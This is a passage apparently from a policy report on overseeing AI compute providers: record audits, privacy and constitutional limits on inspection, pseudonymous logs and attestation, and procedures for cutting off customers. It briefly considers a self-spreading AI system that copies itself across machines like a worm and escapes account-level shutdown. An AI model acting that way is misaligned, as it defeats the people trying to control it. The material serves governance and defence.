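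One part of the export system resembled a records audit. Foreign companies with "validated end-user" status can receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to let BIS review their records on request, including on site. A version of this status for data centres presumably carried a similar duty, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the remote access rule abolished that version.

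The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now expects chip sellers to keep records of the checks a data centre makes on its customers, according to the National Law Review. But a seller wants the sale, has no evident right to test the data centre's logs, and will probably see only what the operator chooses to send. BIS also intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. That threat could encourage host governments to inspect data centres themselves.

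### Private auditors

Cloud companies already pay private auditors to examine their security. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so it is much more useful for judging a log. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. It has traditionally relied on independent assessors who test a service against a federal catalogue of security controls, including those for time stamps, log protection and retention, and account management.

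These audits overlap much of the configuration testing, so a compute auditor could reuse their results. She would need the full report, because a certificate on a website does not show which data centres the audit covered or which tests failed. A provider might have a clean report for its main cloud service but no report for the bare-metal servers it rents to AI developers.

These audits are largely not designed to cover the rest of the programme. They test whether a company protects its systems and its customers' data. They do not aim to establish who ultimately owns each customer or to match every GPU-hour with a user. A shell company with a stand-in owner could rent 1,000 GPUs from a provider with excellent security reports.

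Private auditors also have an incentive to be lenient, since the company under audit usually chooses and pays them and may choose someone else the next year. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors while the provider still paid them. The most practical arrangement is probably for private firms to do the annual configuration tests and the GPU-hour reconciliation, and for government examiners to read the files on the largest customers and repeat some of the private firms' work. The examiners would need a legal right to see the records, within constitutional limits on searches.

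### What an audit of records cannot establish

A provider can pass every test and still have a dishonest customer. The auditor can confirm that the provider followed its procedure and that Larkfield's file contains a genuine certificate and a named owner, but not that the named owner is the real one. If a stand-in signed the papers, the auditor will repeat the mistake in the provider's records.

Auditors also cannot tell from the records what data Larkfield trained its model on, or whether the model can write malicious code. Once Larkfield copies the finished model elsewhere, the provider has no record of who uses it.

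Collusion is even harder to detect. The hardware reconciliation depends on the supplier's delivery records and a physical count, so if the provider bought chips from a smuggler and kept them in an unlisted building, the auditor has nothing to reconcile. A tip from an employee would be more likely to expose this than another sample of files, and the 2024 proposal invited anyone who learned of a violation to notify the Commerce Department. An auditor who visits only one provider also cannot detect work that a customer splits between providers.

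Timing limits an audit even when everyone is honest. If the auditor visits every year on 1 March and Larkfield runs its job from 3 March to 2 May, she will first see the job's records ten months after it ends.

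## Protecting privacy and trade secrets during inspection

An inspector who traces a machine to its customer also learns things that no rule requires her to know, including trade secrets and details of employees' private lives. A logging scheme can limit who sees what, but most limits also make it harder to catch a customer who is breaking the rules.

### What usage records reveal without any content

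A competitor that obtained Larkfield's bill would see 1,024 H100s running from 3 March to 2 May. It could estimate the size of the training run and guess that Larkfield would release a new model in the summer. If it also obtained the administrative log and saw that Larkfield had stopped every server in the fourth week and restarted them two days later, it could infer that the run had probably had a problem. After the release, it could use the number of machines serving users to tell how fast the product was growing.

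The identity file also records Larkfield's owners and perhaps the source of its money. Under the remote access rule, a data centre may need to know which companies Larkfield trains models for, and few businesses would willingly share their client lists.

Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies, so a small developer may be renting compute from a competitor. The competitor's billing department has to know what Larkfield used, but its research department doesn't.

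The records also reveal personal information. Each of M. Osei's sign-ins has a time and an IP address, so two months of them would show when she starts work, whether she works at weekends, and roughly where she was when she travelled. Someone who rents a single GPU in their own name has even less privacy, because all the activity on the account is theirs.

Keeping identities in one place adds the risk of theft. Egan and Heim's identity file would include directors' dates of birth, which can't be changed if they are stolen. A thief could also use a director's details to impersonate her to another provider, which would weaken KYC checks.

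Heim and colleagues judge that providers' ordinary security is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers, if customers also invest in their own security, but not against persistent experts with ample resources. A foreign intelligence service seeking a list of every large AI developer would be an attacker of the second kind. A national register of all providers' identity files would spare investigators some requests, but a single breach would expose everyone in it.

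### Lu's argument about searches

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines how much of this information the US Constitution lets the government demand. She distinguishes transactional data (facts about the rental, such as the customer's name, the payment and the amount of computing) from content (what the customer puts on the machines, including its training data and model). Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their content and keep the keys. Lu concludes that the government can probably require providers to report transactional data, but that encrypted content has much stronger protection.

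She worries that a rule about computing can turn into a demand for customers' content. The requirement to report training in the 2024 proposed rule depended partly on a model's capabilities, which a provider can't determine from a customer's bill. The provider might have to examine the model or its training data, which some customers encrypt to prevent the provider from doing so.

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches binds the government, not private companies. A provider that looks through customers' files for its own business reasons may pass on what it finds. If it searches mainly to help the government, it becomes the government's agent and the amendment applies. Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies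 that choose to search are not government agents. By analogy, a provider that reports a training run it already knows about is probably still a private party, while one that opens training data because a statute requires it to is probably a government agent.

Lu places the 2024 proposal on the safe side of that line because it would have required providers to report training runs they knew about, but not to scan for them. This may be a little generous, since the proposal would also have required providers to describe each year how they detected large training runs, which comes close to requiring them to look for such runs.

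Automatic alerts raise a related problem because the government may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go further than the private party did. If a classifier flags Larkfield's job and nobody at the provider examines it, an official who opens the underlying data sees more than any employee saw. Appeals courts disagree about equivalent cases involving flagged images. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that officials had gone too far, while the Fifth and Sixth held that they had not.

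A government search needs no warrant if it does not intrude on a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Lu compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. The law professor Orin Kerr disputed this comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption is more like writing in a code or a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected such writing from being deciphered or translated. Other scholars reply that an outsider can learn a language but cannot guess a modern encryption key. That seems factually right, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

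The third-party doctrine is a further obstacle to protecting transactional data. Under it, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, and lower courts have since applied it to IP addresses. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way, because providers use these records in their ordinary business.

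Providers might write consent to inspection into their terms of service, but courts are divided on this too. One federal court held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his stored files by accepting the company's terms. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that an internet provider's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu notes that the three big providers' terms leave customers in control of their data and include no notice of monitoring for the police, so those terms may not be enough. A negotiated contract for 1,024 chips would probably be better evidence of consent than a box ticked on a website, because Larkfield's lawyers would have read it.

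### Compelled speech and encryption backdoors

Providers have their own argument under the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts are lenient when the government makes a business disclose facts. Under the test in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A requirement to report that Larkfield used 1,024 chips for 60 days would pass easily. Lu expects courts to be stricter about a duty to make judgements that experts might dispute, such as whether Larkfield's model could help someone attack a power station.

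Lu's strongest objection is to any rule that makes providers break their own encryption. The best-known dispute over such a backdoor began in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that this would be compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the court never fully resolved the question. Lu argues that a compute provider would be in a similar position if it had to build a tool for reading customers' encrypted data. A general monitoring rule would also affect far more people than the demand on Apple, which concerned one phone in one criminal investigation, because it would weaken protection for every customer to find a few of them.

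The argument depends on treating computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 1999 but withdrew the decision. Both cases concerned academics who wanted to share their work, whereas a provider's engineers would be writing a tool to run on its own servers. Some scholars argue that such purely functional code is not protected.

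Lu replies that providers' encryption also expresses their public commitment to privacy. This is probably the weakest step in her case, because it would let almost any company turn a product feature into protected speech by advertising it. Her Fourth Amendment argument avoids this problem and would still protect a customer's encrypted files even if every court decided that a backdoor was functional rather than expressive.

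### Bank records, phone locations and hotel registers

Case law on banks supports logging. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping requirements. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it ruled that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank kept. He had handed them over voluntarily, and the bank's employees saw them in the course of business. The same is true of Larkfield's order for 128 servers.

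In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records. It held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from phone companies. The Court reasoned that these records reveal far more about a person than cheques do, and that people don't really choose to share them, because modern life requires a phone.

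The US Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026, after Lu's note appeared. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of phones near the building. The government argued that no search had taken place, because the police had looked at only two hours of data and the suspect had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Six of the nine justices rejected this, holding that looking at protected data is a search however short the period it covers. The majority also observed that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to some service, so opting in cannot mean giving up all privacy.

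The ruling strengthens Lu's case for protecting content. The majority compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Larkfield's training data and model fit that description well. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, would ask whether the data are the customer's property. He pointed out that Google's users could edit and delete their location history and keep others out of it. Larkfield has the same control over its model, but has no such control over the provider's bill.

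The law is less clear on usage records. The Court left *Miller* in place, and a company's bill for chip-hours looks much more like a bank statement than a map of someone's movements. But months of sign-in times and IP addresses for one named engineer look rather more like the map. IP addresses have no protection under the older cases. Lu cites a case in which the Seventh Circuit distinguished them from phone location because a user has to do something to generate them. That reasoning seems weaker now that the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument about Location History, at least where people use an ordinary service on their phones.

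Courts may take years to settle how far the ruling reaches. Justice Alito, dissenting, believed that it put the law on course to protect any sensitive personal information that third parties collect. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts the decision with *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Because a court might one day protect sign-in histories, a careful legislator would require separate approval before an inspector sees them.

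The provider also has rights in its own records. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The city could still require hotels to keep registers. A compute rule could likewise require logs, but it should let the provider challenge a request for them before facing a penalty. The 2024 proposal gave providers ten days to hand over their written programmes, which would leave time for a challenge if the final rule named someone to hear it.

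The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict requirements that affect how compute providers manage and secure users' data, as Heim and colleagues note. It protects people's personal data, not company information, so it applies far more to Osei's sign-ins than to Larkfield's chip-hours, and Larkfield's trade secrets need other safeguards.

### Four technical protections

Technical measures can enforce some of these limits without relying on an inspector's good behaviour.

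| Protection | What the provider sees | What the inspector sees | What the inspector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate reports | All its own records | Totals by region or type of chip | The ability to trace a machine to a customer |
| Pseudonymous logs | Codes and usage in one office, names in another | Codes and usage, with names only on request | The ability to notice false or linked identities unaided |
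| Approval by two parties | Every request and who approved it | Only the approved files | Speed and surprise |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Machines, hours, power and network traffic | A signed answer from an approved program | The ability to examine the data herself |

### Aggregate reports

An aggregate report contains totals but no customer records. Heim and colleagues recommend such statistics for following trends in AI development and deciding how to distribute computing resources. The European Union already requires similar reports on energy. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity had to report their 2023 energy performance by 15 May 2024, with figures for data traffic and data storage.

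Totals can still reveal a large customer. Suppose a region's total rises by 737,280 H100-hours in April while existing customers' use stays the same. April has 720 hours, so anyone can divide the two numbers and learn that a new customer is running 1,024 chips. A regulator can prevent this by withholding any total that one customer dominates, or by publishing totals for larger regions. Either measure makes the report less useful. No aggregate report can support the GPU-hour reconciliation or the tracing tests that an auditor needs.

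### Pseudonymous logs

A pseudonymous log replaces each customer's name and account number with a code, and a separate identity office keeps the list that connects codes to names. To make each code, the provider has to compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the account number combined with a secret key, and the identity office has to keep that key away from the people who read the logs. If the provider hashed the account number alone, the codes would be easy to reverse. Larkfield's account number, 4471-0932, has eight digits, so anyone with a laptop could hash all 100 million possible numbers and look up the matches.

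Here is one query passing through such a system. Assume that the law requires a report on any training run above 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and that an inspector is looking for runs nobody reported. The provider has 4,000 customers. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Step | What the inspector asks for | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every code with more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and no report on file | Six codes, with numbers of chips and dates |
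| 2 | The classifier's daily verdicts on those six | C-7F3A was training on 58 of 60 days, C-19D0 on 11 of 40, and the other four on none |
| 3 | The names behind C-7F3A and C-19D0 | Approval for C-7F3A only, because the written test is training on most days |
| 4 | The identity file for C-7F3A | Larkfield's legal name, address and owners |

The inspector has found an unreported run without learning anything that identifies the other 3,994 customers. She doesn't know Osei's name either. If Larkfield replied that a thief had used its account, she would have to make a new request for the sign-in records.

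The police in *Chatrie* used a system of this kind. Google first gave them location data without names for 19 users who had been near the credit union. The police chose nine, and Google supplied an extra hour of their movements, still without names. The police then chose three, and Google identified those users, including Chatrie.

The case also shows how such a system can fail. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", and gave no test for choosing whom to keep. Justice Jackson noted in a concurrence that the officers first wanted the additional data on all 19 and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. In her view, the later steps were unconstitutional because no magistrate checked them. The majority left that question to the lower court. A compute provider might not push back against its regulator as Google did against the officers, so the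 rule should state the test for each step and name an outsider to apply it.

Removing names does not always make people anonymous. Three of the nine nameless users in that case had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital, which could be enough to identify them. Large compute customers have a similar problem. If Larkfield announced in March that it had started training on 1,024 H100s, anyone reading the log could match the announcement to C-7F3A. Pseudonyms work quite well for a student with one GPU but much less well for developers with the most valuable trade secrets.

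Changing the codes every month would make customers harder to recognise, but it would also hide the run. Larkfield's job would appear under one code in March, another in April and a third for its last day or so in May. None of the codes would show much more than 10²⁴ operations, so the first step of the query would miss all three. Each code therefore has to last at least as long as the legal period for counting computing. Pooling counts across providers, as Seferis and Fist propose, would require every provider to use the same code for a given customer. Providers would then have to share a key or a central service for making the codes, and anyone who stole the key or broke into the service could identify customers across the industry.

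Replacing customers' names with codes also makes it harder for auditors to spot connections between them. An auditor reading a list of names might notice that three customers have the same director. With codes, the three would look unrelated unless the identity office had already compared their owners and marked the link.

### Approval by two parties

Separating names from logs achieves little if one administrator can open both. A stronger system requires two people from different organisations to approve each release, for example an official at the identity office and a judge or other outsider. Software can enforce this by splitting the key that unlocks an identity file. It generates a random number as long as the key, gives that number to the identity office, and gives the outsider the key minus that number. The subtraction wraps round like the hours on a clock, so the result is random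 as well. Adding the two numbers restores the key, but neither number alone reveals anything about it.

The system also records who asked for each file, why, and who approved the request. Auditors can sample this access log just as they sample customer files, and look for releases with no matching case. The log itself needs protection because it shows which companies are under investigation, and a company like Larkfield would want to know that someone had opened its file.

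Delay is the most obvious drawback. If someone is using a rented server to attack a hospital, investigators cannot wait two days for a signature. An emergency procedure could let one person open a file at once and require the outsider to review the decision afterwards. The US Supreme Court similarly preserved an exception for warrantless searches in emergencies.

Requiring approval can also give the provider advance warning of a surprise inspection. If an auditor has to name the 59 files she wants a week in advance, the provider has time to repair them. The outsider could instead approve the size of the sample and let the auditor draw the files at random on the day. Two approvers can still collude, or may be so busy that they approve requests without reviewing them, so somebody should check how often they refuse.

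### Confidential computing and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data while a program is using it. The hardware creates an isolated area that the cloud provider's staff and software cannot read. Lu reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer versions of confidential computing, and that Google's documentation lists AI as one of its uses.

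A customer needs evidence that the isolated area is real before sending secrets to it. Attestation provides this in several steps:

1. The customer's computer sends the server a new random number.
2. The server's chip computes a hash of the software loaded in the isolated area.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a private key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the software it expected.
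5. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts its data.

The random number stops a dishonest provider from replaying an old signature from a machine that has since changed.

This arrangement keeps Larkfield's model and data from the provider. As with bare-metal rental, the provider can still count chip-hours and take measurements from outside the machine, but it loses some of the evidence from inside. It also can't look at content later, so a court order to hand over Larkfield's training data would be useless. Google made a similar change in July 2025, when it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer warrants of the kind used against Chatrie.

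The same technology could help inspectors if used the other way round. Larkfield and the regulator would agree on a checking program and run it in an isolated area with access to Larkfield's training records. The program would output a single answer, such as whether the run exceeded 10²⁵ operations. The inspector would see that answer and a signed statement that the agreed program had produced it, but not the records. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing may eventually let customers prove what kind of data they trained on, or that they ran a particular safety test, but that it needs more research first.

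An early use of signed statements identifying a customer's software could be to check claims to the remote access rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems. Such a statement would be far better evidence than the customer's word, although someone would first have to examine the software to confirm that it was a recommender.

Attestation shows which program ran, but it doesn't show that the program was a good test or that it received all the data. Larkfield could give the checker the records of one training run and leave out another, so the inspector would still need the provider's machine-hours to confirm that the records covered every chip Larkfield had rented. She also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would let someone forge the statement. And she can only ask questions that an approved program was written to answer, so she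 may miss something unexpected that an auditor might notice when reading ordinary records.

Lu favours such privacy-preserving tools partly for legal reasons. If a chip reports only the amount of computing, the provider does not have to look at customers' data and has less reason to object that the requirement is burdensome. But a mandate to install reporting software would be hard to reconcile with her view that code is speech. She could answer that reporting a number does not contradict a provider's promises about privacy, whereas a backdoor does. Voluntary use avoids the problem, since a customer who wants to prove something to a regulator can agree to run the checker.

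### Whether billing data is enough

Some of these protections would be unnecessary if inspectors needed only the bill and basic telemetry. Heim and colleagues come close to this position, arguing that non-confidential information, most of which providers already have, can establish the two most useful facts about a workload: its general type and the amount of computing it used. They propose that regulators could see high-level usage data on request, while more detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case required them. Lu makes a similar recommendation on legal grounds, because objective measurements of computing are the records least likely to raise constitutional problems.

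An inspector who only wants to find every customer above a size limit gains little from reading their training data, as Larkfield's bill showed for the European threshold. An inspector who does read the data also has to protect it.

Billing data works less well when a rule depends on what a model can do or what the customer uses it for. Lu acknowledges that the information that is easiest to measure and least intrusive may not best indicate danger. She also cites existing harmful or potentially harmful models that needed little computing, which a size limit would miss no matter what the inspector was allowed to read.

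If bills and telemetry gave an inspector a specific reason to suspect a customer, she could ask the customer to run an attested check. If the customer refused, she could ask a court for a warrant for the content. A provider without the keys could not produce readable data even under a warrant, so she would then have to seek the data from the customer.

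## Withdrawing a customer's access

If an inspector confirms that a customer has forged its papers or hidden a training run, the compute provider can stop serving that customer. The effect depends on how fast the provider acts and what the customer has already copied to other machines.

### Why rented chips are easier to control than sold ones

In their 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan compare export controls on chips with controls on renting access to them. A cloud provider keeps the hardware, so it can reduce or end a customer's service at any stage. When chips are exported, a government can control where they go first, but it has no direct control over where the buyer sends them next or how the buyer uses them. If it discovers a violation, it can sanction the buyer, but the chips keep working. Chips with built-in limits on their use would narrow this difference, but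 in 2023 they were still a subject of research.

Heim and Egan concluded that the United States could wait before barring whole countries from renting large amounts of compute. It would block organisations on the Entity List, monitor everyone else's use, and extend the restrictions quickly if the next generation of models proved dangerous. They warned that a broader ban would push customers towards providers in less regulated countries.

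The argument holds only if the government recognises the danger before the customer finishes training its model. A developer that finishes in March keeps the model even if officials decide in June that nobody in its country should have been able to train one.

### What the customer keeps

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with 1,024 H100s, trained a model of 70 billion parameters and stored each one in 16 bits, or two bytes. The file would be 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

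140 × 8 ÷ 10 = 112 seconds

Larkfield could therefore copy the model, the product of sixty days of work, out of the data centre in under two minutes. It could then run the model on one server with eight H100s, which it could own or rent anywhere, and closing Larkfield's account would not affect that copy.

Developers also save checkpoints, snapshots of an unfinished model that let them resume training later. A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone, but Larkfield could still copy one out in minutes. If the provider cut Larkfield off on day 50 and Larkfield had a recent checkpoint elsewhere, it would need another provider for only the last ten days of training. Its main loss would be the time spent finding 1,024 chips.

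### From decision to restoration

In the earlier case, Larkfield forged its ownership papers. Cutting it off requires a decision by someone with authority, such as a manager acting under the contract, or a regulator or court acting under a law. The written decision should give the reason and the evidence, and list every account that belongs to the same owner. If Larkfield has four accounts and the decision lists only one, Larkfield can move its work to the other three. Two people should approve a decision to cut off a large customer, because otherwise one mistaken or bribed employee could shut down a company.

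The provider then blocks new jobs by setting Larkfield's quota, the number of machines it may run, to zero. It should do this before it stops any running machines, because customers' software often orders a replacement automatically when a machine fails.

Changing a customer's password may not cancel their other credentials. After someone signs in, a cloud service commonly issues a temporary token, which the person's software presents with each later command. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the password still works. For example, if M. Osei, the Larkfield engineer, receives a one-hour token at 09:00 and the provider disables her password at 09:05, she may be able to give commands until 10:00. Keys that engineers create for software may have no expiry date, and an AI agent may have created more keys for other agents.

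A provider that cuts off a whole company can avoid this problem by refusing every command from the account, whatever token comes with it. If a thief has stolen one key from an honest customer, the provider needs to cancel only that key and the credentials created with it, which it can do only if it recorded which key created each credential.

None of this stops a job that is already running. Larkfield's servers can keep calculating without a valid password, so the provider has to halt the machines or disconnect them. It can do this even with bare-metal rentals, because it controls the power and the network. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips constantly depend on one another's results, so cutting the links between servers would stall the whole job.

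Disconnecting a machine from the network is often better than switching it off, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may hold the attacker's program or the key to an encrypted disk. If an attack is in progress, the provider should disconnect the machine before dealing with quotas and credentials.

Next, the provider preserves the evidence by suspending automatic deletion, copying the disks, and saving the administrative log, telemetry and bills with the case file. Closing an account too quickly can destroy some of this evidence. If the administrative log files are in the customer's own storage, as with AWS, the provider might erase them along with the rest of the account's data.

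The provider should tell the customer which accounts it has stopped, why, how to challenge the decision and how long the customer's data will remain available. Advance notice gives an honest customer time to correct a mistake, but it also gives a dishonest one far more than the 112 seconds it needs to move a model elsewhere. If the purpose is to prevent that, the provider has to block outgoing transfers before it sends the notice. Blocking transfers goes well beyond ending a service because it withholds something the customer made, so the provider would want a court order or a clear contract term first.

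If Larkfield appeals successfully, the provider restores the account. It issues new credentials, because someone may have copied the old ones, and raises the quota in stages while it checks that the machines and data are intact. Larkfield can then resume from its last checkpoint. If the provider deleted the checkpoint along with the account, Larkfield can't recover the work even though it won the appeal.

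A customer that one provider has cut off can apply to another. In the United States, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) restricted access to identity records but let providers share "threat information" with one another. It did not define this term, so providers could not be sure that it included the name of a customer they had dropped. If providers do share warnings, one mistake could shut a company out of the whole industry. Each warning should therefore state its grounds and carry an expiry date, and the provider that issued it should have to tell every recipient if an appeal succeeds.

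### What each delay costs

The compute formula gives the amount of work a customer can do while others decide how to respond. A customer running 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation on 16-bit numbers performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Delay | Operations in that time | Share of a 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.004 per cent |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.05 per cent |
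| 1 day | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 per cent |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 33 per cent |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 100 per cent |

A token that stays valid for an hour makes almost no difference to a training run, but a month of letters between lawyers would give this customer enough time to pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Someone using a rented server to break into a hospital may finish within the hour and may need only that one server, so a delay of minutes in withdrawing access matters. For a training run, delay matters on a scale of weeks, except in the last hours, when a short delay gives the customer a finished model instead of an unfinished one.

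The provider needs staff on duty at night with the power to act alone against attacks. It usually has time to get a second opinion before withdrawing access over a training run, and often has time to hear the customer's case.

### Measures short of closing the account

Closing an account is the most severe of several options. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could also slow a customer's access, limit certain workloads until a regulator approves them, turn off the workload of concern, or impose a fine. They compare a temporary limit to a bank flagging a payment for review. In the gentlest arrangement they describe, the provider withholds large clusters until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained whatever approval the law requires, so no running job has to be interrupted if the approval never comes.

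The U.S. Department of Commerce said that providers with approved abuse-prevention programmes could also change a customer's passwords, accept only trusted methods of payment, or reopen the account under a new number. These measures suit cases of stolen credentials, because they shut out the thief without ending the customer's access.

Here is how some of the measures would affect Larkfield with 25 days of its job left (the cases are illustrative):

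| Measure | Effect on Larkfield | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| Quota cut from 1,024 chips to 128 | The remaining 25 days of work take about 200 | An ownership check is overdue |
| Hold pending review | The job pauses and the data stay in place | Telemetry suggests an unreported training run |
| Single job stopped | Training ends, but Larkfield's existing product keeps running | Larkfield lacks permission for this run only |
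| Account closed | Everything ends, after a period for retrieving data | The provider has proved that the papers are forged |

A quota cut is probably the most underrated of these. It slows the customer down without destroying anything, and the provider can reverse it in minutes.

To stop a single job, the provider must know which machines are running it. It can often work this out from telemetry and network traffic, or ask the customer. Heim and colleagues rate account-level enforcement as "highly feasible", since providers control their hardware physically and through software and already use this control widely. They judge that providers cannot currently enforce rules against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

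Suppose Larkfield serves users with two models on 100 rented servers, and a regulator bans one of the models. The provider can't easily tell from outside which servers run the banned model. It can either shut down all 100, which also cuts off users of the permitted model, or rely on Larkfield to remove the banned one. It also can't tell whether another customer is running a copy. This gap is serious in one of the cases that Heim and colleagues want providers to handle, an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm, because closing one account would stop only the copies in that account.

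Model-level enforcement may become possible with some technical effort. Attestation could help if servers ran only software whose fingerprint appeared on an approved list. A list of banned models would be much weaker, because changing a single parameter would give a model a new fingerprint.

### Special measures in the 2024 proposed rule

The 2024 proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce order American providers to refuse or restrict certain foreign customers. These orders, called special measures, could apply to customers in a particular foreign country if a significant number of people there used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or supplied those services to people who did. They could also apply to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Steptoe, a law firm, noted that the proposal did not name any country or person as a target.

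Under the procedure described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble, Commerce could open an investigation itself or act on a referral from another agency or a provider. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the State, Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and then publish a determination and its grounds.

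When considering a measure against a foreign person, the Secretary had to weigh how far that person's services had legitimate uses and whether a milder step would be enough. In choosing a measure, the Secretary also had to consider the burden on American providers, the effect on legitimate business, and any serious effect on public health or safety. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension.

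The timetable was slow. Under the regulatory text, the measure would take effect as soon as the Secretary issued the determination, but providers would have 180 days to comply. Determinations would take effect 30 days after publication according to the preamble. The two can be reconciled if 30 days was the formal start and 180 days the deadline for compliance. Steptoe also read the text as giving providers 180 days.

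In 180 days Larkfield could run its 60-day job three times. In the same period, a customer with 10,000 H100s could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Hackers who use a server for only an afternoon would have left long before then, and because the determination was public, anyone it named would know to leave. Special measures could at best keep known offenders from returning, and only if identity checks detected the same people under new names. Providers could voluntarily act sooner.

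The measures also applied only to malicious cyber activity by foreigners, so they would not have covered a foreign company that trained a large model without engaging in such activity, or any American company.

Some respondents to Commerce's 2021 consultation doubted that the measures would work, and others feared that the threat alone would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. That fear seems reasonable for the measure against whole countries, because a legitimate business could lose its servers over what others in its country did.

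The proposal set out a quicker procedure, with clearer steps, for foreign resellers. If a provider found signs that a reseller was not reporting large training runs, it had to notify the reseller and ask for written evidence that it was complying or had fixed the problem. If the reseller then failed to fix the problem, the provider had to suspend it, and could resume service only after receiving "adequate assurances" about the future. This is the closest the proposal comes to a full cycle of warning, suspension and restoration. But suspending a reseller would also have cut off all its customers because of the reseller's own failure.

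### Contract terms

Until a law requires a provider to cut off a customer, the provider's power to do so comes mainly from its contract. Besides the audit and suspension rights mentioned earlier, Katten advise data centres to reserve a right to terminate and to prohibit use and resale by companies from restricted countries.

An audit right lets the provider ask Larkfield for its share register when it suspects a hidden owner, and a suspension right lets it pause the service while the ownership is still unclear. The provider needs a firmer finding to use its termination right, because Larkfield would lose a two-month project and might sue. Without a suspension right, the provider must either keep serving a customer it suspects or break the contract on incomplete evidence, and the risk of a lawsuit would push it towards continuing.

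The contract's wording matters most where it sets out when a provider may suspend a customer it suspects of a breach. If the provider must first prove the breach, the suspension will come too late for most purposes. But a provider that also develops AI could use a right to suspend for any reason against a competitor. A sensible clause would require a stated and reasonable suspicion, limit the length of the suspension, and specify who pays for the idle chips.

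### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* identifies the customer as Unit 8200, the military's main signals intelligence organisation.

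The legal basis was Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. According to Smith, the company searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not look at the ministry's content. It found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

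A compute provider would have roughly the same records about Larkfield, so the case shows that a provider can act against a powerful customer on business records. But a storage bill can establish only that a customer kept a great deal of data in the Netherlands, not that the data were phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that an outside law firm later reached the same findings, again without examining the stored data.

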